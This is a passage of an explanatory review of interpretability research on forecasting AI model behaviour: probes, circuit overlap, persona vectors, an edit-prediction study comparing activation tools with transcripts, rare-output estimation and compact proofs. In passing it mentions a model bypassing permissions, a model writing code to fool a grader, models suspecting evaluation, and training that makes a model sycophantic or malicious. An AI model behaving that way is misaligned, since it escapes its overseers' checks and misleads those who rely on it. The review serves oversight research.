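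The two studies made different kinds of forecast, and the answer probably depends on which kind one wants. Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many networks would follow. The training that produces a rule can also produce a side effect that indicates which rule a network will follow. The side effect should remain a useful indicator as long as new networks come from similar training, and the AUC did fall from 0.85 to 0.73 when the settings were new. Huang and colleagues predicted whether a single network's individual answers would be right. For that kind of forecast, a side effect has to keep varying with the answers as the prompts change, and a change as small as a currency sign could end that correlation.

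Features that causally affect a model's answer don't always predict whether it will be right. An ordinary probe trained on the activations that held the price checks still fell from an AUC of 0.96 to 0.69 with the new currency. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it would be right, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it later makes a mistake. A forecaster who expects the inputs to change has good reason to prefer causal features, but still needs to test the forecasts on changed inputs.

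The studies also differ in what the forecaster must already have. Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the unfamiliar prompt, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't discover a prompt nobody has thought of. Li and colleagues made their forecasts from familiar strings alone, but relied on comparing 270 small networks. Individual heads may be less informative in larger models. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), attention patterns alone predicted whether a language model's output was correct with only 55% to 70% accuracy.

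### When the same parts do the work

Researchers can also check whether a model uses the same parts on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, without working out what those parts compute. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on sums in digits, such as "44 + 22", and on the same sums in words. Median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

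For each model, the researchers identified the 1% of units that contributed most to its answers on sums in digits and compared them with the units that contributed most on sums in words. Models with more overlap tended to do better in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the trend in Italian was too weak to be sure of. The digit units also helped predict individual answers. When they contributed little to a sum in words, the answer was almost always wrong. When they contributed a lot, the answer could be right or wrong, so the method predicts failure more reliably than success.

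In the one model where the researchers compared the two, a simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, did at least as well. Uncertainty accounted for 12% of the variation in correctness in English, against 11% for the digit units, and 20% in Spanish, against 5%. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theory of when the overlap should predict success.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, apply a similar idea to 48 image classifiers faced with a new style of picture. Their score rewards a network for using similar circuits to recognise the same thing in different styles, and different circuits for different things:

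score = average similarity for the same class − average similarity between different classes

Suppose that, for every class, a network's circuits for photographs and cartoons have a similarity of 0.8, while its circuits for different classes, such as dogs and horses, have a similarity of 0.3. The network's score is the difference, 0.5. The ranking of networks by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on a new style. The best of three measures that compared activations instead of circuits reached 0.58. The paper also proves that the score's ranking approaches the true one as the number of sampled styles grows, but the proof assumes that more accurate networks have higher scores, which is most of what one would want to know. The support for that assumption comes from the experiments.

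*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest that would test such predictions on harder reasoning. Entrants would use a model's internals to predict whether it would still solve an olympiad mathematics problem after certain alterations. In a trial with one model, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

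### Predicting a particular mistake

Someone who understands a mechanism may be able to name an input that would break it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, did this after studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. Suppose lines can have at most 50 characters and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to work out the line's length internally.

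The researchers found attention heads that help keep this count by using the previous line break as a starting point. They then looked at other kinds of text and found that, in records of code changes, the same heads sometimes used the marker "@@" instead. This suggested that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary prose, where it means nothing. When the researchers inserted it into the passage about aluminium without changing the line's length, it diverted some of the heads' attention and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

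To check whether any odd characters would have had the same effect, the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most had only a moderate effect on the probability of a line break, originally 0.79, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. A few strings, mostly ones that occur in code, had a much larger effect. In general, the more a string diverted the heads' attention, the more it disrupted the prediction.

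This comes close to Amodei's hope of finding the weak part in the watch before it breaks, since the researchers used what they knew of the parts to predict a specific fault on an unfamiliar input. But it took a detailed study of one small skill, and they found most of the other damaging strings by trying them. They also recommend studying tasks that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have clear mechanisms, but a developer worried about rare misbehaviour can't choose what to study on that basis.

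### Forecasting the effect of training

Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced in 2025, can help to forecast how training will change a model, rather than how an unchanged model will respond to new inputs. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. To find one, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, average its activations over each set of answers, and subtract one average from the other. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in *Where is the Mind?* that such directions help to explain why training on insecure code can give a model a broadly malicious character.

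To forecast the effect of a dataset, researchers run the untrained model on the dataset's answers and measure how far its activations lie along the vector. They compare this with the model's own answers to the same prompts:

expected push = average position of the dataset's answers − average position of the model's own answers

If the averages for sycophancy are 2.5 and 1.0, the difference of 1.5 suggests that training on the dataset will make the model more sycophantic. A difference near zero suggests little change. Unlike distances between prompts, persona vectors account for the dataset's answers, so they could in principle distinguish Betley's insecure code from his secure code.

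These forecasts work only if the direction keeps its meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for the traits it studied within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's initial training, and they remained mostly effective for steering the finished model. But *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the direction for a trait depends on the character the model is playing, and that directions taken from the default assistant may work less well for other characters. This is a problem for forecasters because the most worrying kind of training changes the model's character.

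A forecaster can also try to predict the effect of training without looking inside the model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had an AI model read a dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple formula combined these ratings with how often each kind of misbehaviour had emerged in earlier training runs and how prone the model already was to it. On new models and datasets, the formula predicted with an AUC of 0.80 whether misbehaviour would increase. Leading AI models that gave their own forecasts scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The researchers measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which are only a rough guide to what a model does in conversation. Still, reading the data is a natural baseline for persona vectors, since anyone who can run a model on a training set can also read it.

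## Whether internal evidence predicts better than behavioural evidence

A forecaster with full access to a model can read its transcripts, run it again or examine its activations, all of which take time and money. The practical question is whether examining activations improves a forecast that already uses transcripts and repeated runs, for the same total effort. The studies of unfamiliar inputs don't settle this, even where internal signals did well, because they compared those signals with simple measures such as the model's confidence. None of them had a capable forecaster read what the model had written.

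*Would this change your answer?*, which researchers at Anthropic and the Anthropic Fellows Program published in August 2026, makes this comparison.

### Would this edit change the behaviour?

The researchers needed real behaviours whose causes they could check. They built an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find them, in four steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, and collect 30 responses to each.
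2. Have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent investigate each behaviour with 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, runs the model again and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30. The names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the mistake.

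The researchers relied only on the measured effects of the edits and did not assume the agent's explanations were true, since an AI-written explanation can be convincing but partly wrong. From each investigation they took up to two edits that had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and up to two that had changed it by no more than 15.

Another model, the predictor, then received the transcript, the original rate of the behaviour and a description of one edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the rate by at least 30 points. Even the ineffective edits were plausible, because the agent had chosen to try each one.

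### Three tools for reading activations

Some predictors could also consult one of three tools, up to five times per question:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* turns an activation into a description in ordinary words.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into a few active features from a large fixed set, each with a short label.

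All three had helped in earlier "auditing games", in which an investigator tries to discover a quirk that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. They did not help here. These are the AUCs on 1,294 questions about Gemma:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
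| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The differences are tiny for the first two predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The results were the same with a second model, Qwen3-8B, and with more or fewer tool calls. Having Claude Fable 5 tune the prompts and settings for each tool overnight didn't help either.

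The comparison favoured the tools because a predictor with a tool had everything the other predictor had, plus the tool's output and extra computation. It would have had an advantage even if the tool had been only as useful as the transcript for the same effort.

### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did take the tools' output into account, which sometimes led them to the right answer. In one case, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor initially gave a probability of 0.50 that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. It lowered this to 0.25 because the autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that can generate text and models that can't. The lower estimate was better, since the added requirement did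 not change Gemma's recommendation.

In another case the tool was misleading. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set for themselves, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default eliminated the behaviour. Without the autoencoder's descriptions, the predictor had noticed where the name came from. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the descriptions were full of references to famous streamers. After reading them, the predictor concluded that the default didn't matter and lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32.

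To predict the effect of an edit, the predictor needs to know whether a feature of the prompt causes the behaviour. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but they almost never stated the causal link between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions the predictor requested stated this link in three cases (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token in the transcripts raised the figure to 1.2%.

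Vaguer clues supporting the proposed cause were more common, appearing in the descriptions for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. A forecast based on these clues alone had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for one based on the transcript on the same questions. Adding the clues to the transcript improved the AUC by 0.001. The predictors rarely found the causal link they were looking for, so they tended to conclude that the edit would do nothing. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

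This also explains why the tools succeed in auditing games. If researchers have trained a model to keep a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. The `randomNum` mistake involved no such concept, because its cause was visible in the prompt.

The activations may lack the causal links, in which case a forecaster would have to study the weights or circuits, or they may contain links that the tools fail to extract. The study doesn't show which. It also tested only tools that read activations. The researchers excluded methods that change them, such as the swaps that predicted whether Llama would judge prices correctly, because changing a model's activations comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to forecast. The null result is therefore compatible with the success of those swaps.

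### What the test leaves out

Anyone who can run the model can answer this test's questions directly, by making the edit and seeing what happens. A whole investigation, including experiments, costs about one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model. The researchers accept this and regard the test as a stand-in for questions that sampling can't answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being tested. They also point out that most of the behaviours they studied were simple, like a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. A model that writes code to fool a grader might represent what it is doing more distinctly, which would give the tools more to detect. They still think that failing on simple, checkable cases is a bad sign for harder ones.

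The test may also favour the transcript because the investigating agent got its ideas from reading prompts and responses, so it was unlikely to ask about a cause that nobody would think of from the text. Interpretability tools are often said to be best at suggesting such causes. The researchers examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour, such as answering an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This weakens the argument for the tools, though there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes.

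### Causal claims in system cards

Anthropic uses tools like these in its own system cards. *Would this change your answer?* quotes claims from them, including that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This describes a belief, but it is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it thought doing so was illegitimate. That is a claim about what the model would have done if its belief had been different, and the tools failed to support claims of this kind.

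The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence until the tools improve. Ideally, someone would test such a claim by changing the prompt or the activations, though it is often hard to design a change that isolates one cause. The researchers also note that most case studies in system cards don't include a forecast or diagnosis from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool contributed. Reporting results with and without the tool would take little effort and seems clearly worth doing.

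The researchers don't recommend giving up the tools. If a tool's output unexpectedly describes concealment, it may alert a developer to something worth investigating, even if it can't show that the concealment caused anything. The negative result is more credible because three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in its tools succeeding.

### Training on the experiments

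The same experiments can teach a model to predict how edits affect its own behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 yes-or-no questions about its own transcripts, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Both became substantially better at predicting these effects in new investigations, including some based on simulated conversations of a kind not used in training. Their AUCs came within 0.03 of those of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without special training.

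Some of the improvement carried over to a task that was not part of the training. Users asked whether somebody in a story had behaved badly and gave their own opinion, and the model had to say whether its answer would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 67% and 12%. On exam questions with hints, however, the trained model still said yes in 53% of the cases where the hint had made no difference.

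A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. The models had learned how Qwen or Llama tends to behave, which requires no privileged access. The gain therefore came from behavioural evidence, and a developer could get it by training a separate predictor without changing the original model.

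### When structure beats sampling

Internal evidence has a better chance against sampling when the behaviour is too rare to sample. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. (The centre, known as ARC, is a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment.) Suppose that a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

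10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18

A tester would need about 10^18 samples to see a catastrophe. A tester who knew about the three conditions could estimate the rate of each separately, with about 3 million samples in all, and multiply the three rates.

The estimate is accurate only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, and a few million samples would probably reveal the error. But if the third condition always holds when the first two do, the true chance is 10^-12, a million times the estimate, and 3 million samples would not reveal the error. A forecaster can use structure to estimate chances far too small to measure from samples, but needs good evidence for that structure from inside the system, because the samples may not reveal even very large errors.

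Jones and colleagues also go beyond the data when they extrapolate from the most dangerous queries, but their method assumes a regular pattern in the model's outputs and requires no explanation of what produces those outputs.

### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared both kinds of estimate on real but very small language models, with one, two or four layers. They defined eight sources of random text, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and asked how often each model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens that ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each method could use the equivalent of only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be of much use.

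One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different source that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Each input that produces the output counts as

weight = chance of the input under the original source / chance under the new source

Suppose only one input produces the output, and the chance of drawing it is one in a million from the original source and one in ten from the new one. In 1,000 draws from the new source, it appears about 100 times, each time with a weight of 10^-6 / 0.1 = 10^-5. The estimate is 100 × 10^-5 / 1,000, or one in a million, which matches the output's probability under the original source. Wu and Hilton built the new source using the model's gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the score of the rare output.

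The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any input that produces the output. Its better version takes the activations just before the model scores the possible next tokens and splits each one into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It then assumes the parts are fully independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output.

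Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Activation extrapolation also beat ordinary sampling, although its simpler version barely did. Importance sampling needs access to the model's internals to calculate gradients, but it uses the gradients to search for inputs that trigger the behaviour, much as attackers do, and doesn't depend on any understanding of the model. So at equal effort, access to the internals did improve the estimates, but mostly by making the behavioural test more efficient.

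A search can also fail completely. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. Importance sampling would find no such input and estimate the probability as zero. But if we treat the bits as random, we can easily estimate the chance of any particular output at about one in 2^256. Wu and Hilton use this example to explain why they remain interested in the losing approach. Similarly, someone who has seen the mechanism of the lock with a million codes can say how many of them open it.

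*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds faults in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, the search often finds no triggering input, so the estimate is zero. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts of an activation need not be independent. The example of the three conditions has the same weakness.

Importance sampling also requires the exact probability of each input under the original input distribution, while activation extrapolation needs only samples from it. Wu and Hilton used input distributions in which every token was chosen independently, unlike the text users write. The behaviour they tried to predict was a single output token, whereas the failures that worry developers usually take many steps.

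### Deducing an average from the weights

ARC has since made beating sampling its main technical goal. It conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network's weights, that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", a term ARC doesn't define formally but uses to mean that the algorithm deduces the answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples.

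Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs somebody tries. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would count those hundred inputs as exceptions and keep 0 as its estimate for all other inputs until it found a structural reason to change it. It avoids Goodman's problem by not extending the pattern to untested inputs, but it can be badly wrong if its explanation of the network is incomplete.

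ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations, which could be as long and as hard to understand as the network itself. If the approach works, it will produce forecasts from a model's internals without anyone gaining the kind of understanding most interpretability researchers want.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reported the first strong results, using multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) like those inside a transformer. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it.

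For a single neuron the calculation is easy. Suppose a neuron outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, and its inputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples would typically miss this by about 0.006. In a deep network the neurons affect one another, and their inputs no longer follow bell curves. The method therefore also tracks how the neurons vary together, starting with pairs. Tracking larger groups makes it more accurate but takes more computation.

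The researchers tested networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same amount of computation, the best versions of their method had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The researchers also proved, under certain assumptions, that their method outperforms sampling at any fixed depth once the layers are wide enough.

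The advantage was greatest for rare events. For events that occur about once in 570,000 inputs, the method estimated the probability with a relative error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. An estimate from that many samples would almost always be zero, because none of them would contain the event.

These networks were untrained, with about 330,000 random weights. This is a serious limitation for forecasting, because training creates the structure that makes a model's behaviour worth forecasting, and the method's guarantees don't cover that structure. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress, but no full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights had been trained. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) says that good estimates for trained networks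 are difficult to get "even for tiny models".

ARC hopes to solve the problem for random networks first and then adapt the solution to each step of training. It launched the contest with AIcrowd, which hosts such competitions, to find better methods for networks with eight hidden layers, where its own had begun to fail. Every entry had the same limit on computation, and entrants could use sampling, so internal evidence could gain an advantage only through its accuracy.

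The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a long-term plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Wu and colleagues admit that their broader conjecture is bold. It implies, for instance, that a person could estimate how often one chess program will beat another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play.

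### Shorter proofs from better explanations

A mechanistic explanation can sometimes provide a guarantee about a model's performance, which an estimate does not. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Each transformer had one layer, with attention heads but no perceptron block, and had to pick the largest of several numbers.

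Suppose a model must output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and someone who knows nothing about how the model works can prove its exact accuracy by running it on all of them. If the explanation is that an attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, about 4,000 short checks might be enough instead. These would test whether the larger number in each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs attracts sufficiently more attention, and whether the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly.

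The shorter proof usually guarantees less. It has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible, so it might guarantee only 90% accuracy for a model that is right 99% of the time. A better explanation leaves out less, so the guarantee can be closer to the model's actual accuracy.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to more efficient proofs, and they could judge how faithful an explanation was by the tightness of the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for testing any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it. One advantage is that it needs no human or AI predictor, who might work out the right answer without the explanation.

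However, the method has so far needed an explanation of nearly everything in the model. The proof has to assume the worst case for each small unexplained part, and these assumptions add up until the guarantee is very weak. Gross and colleagues call this a key obstacle, and they met it even in one-layer models with a very simple task. They were also unable to shorten the part of the proof about what the attention heads copy, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from the proofs. They suggest that assuming a typical case instead of the worst one may help. That would bring the method closer to ARC's, but it would give up the guarantee.
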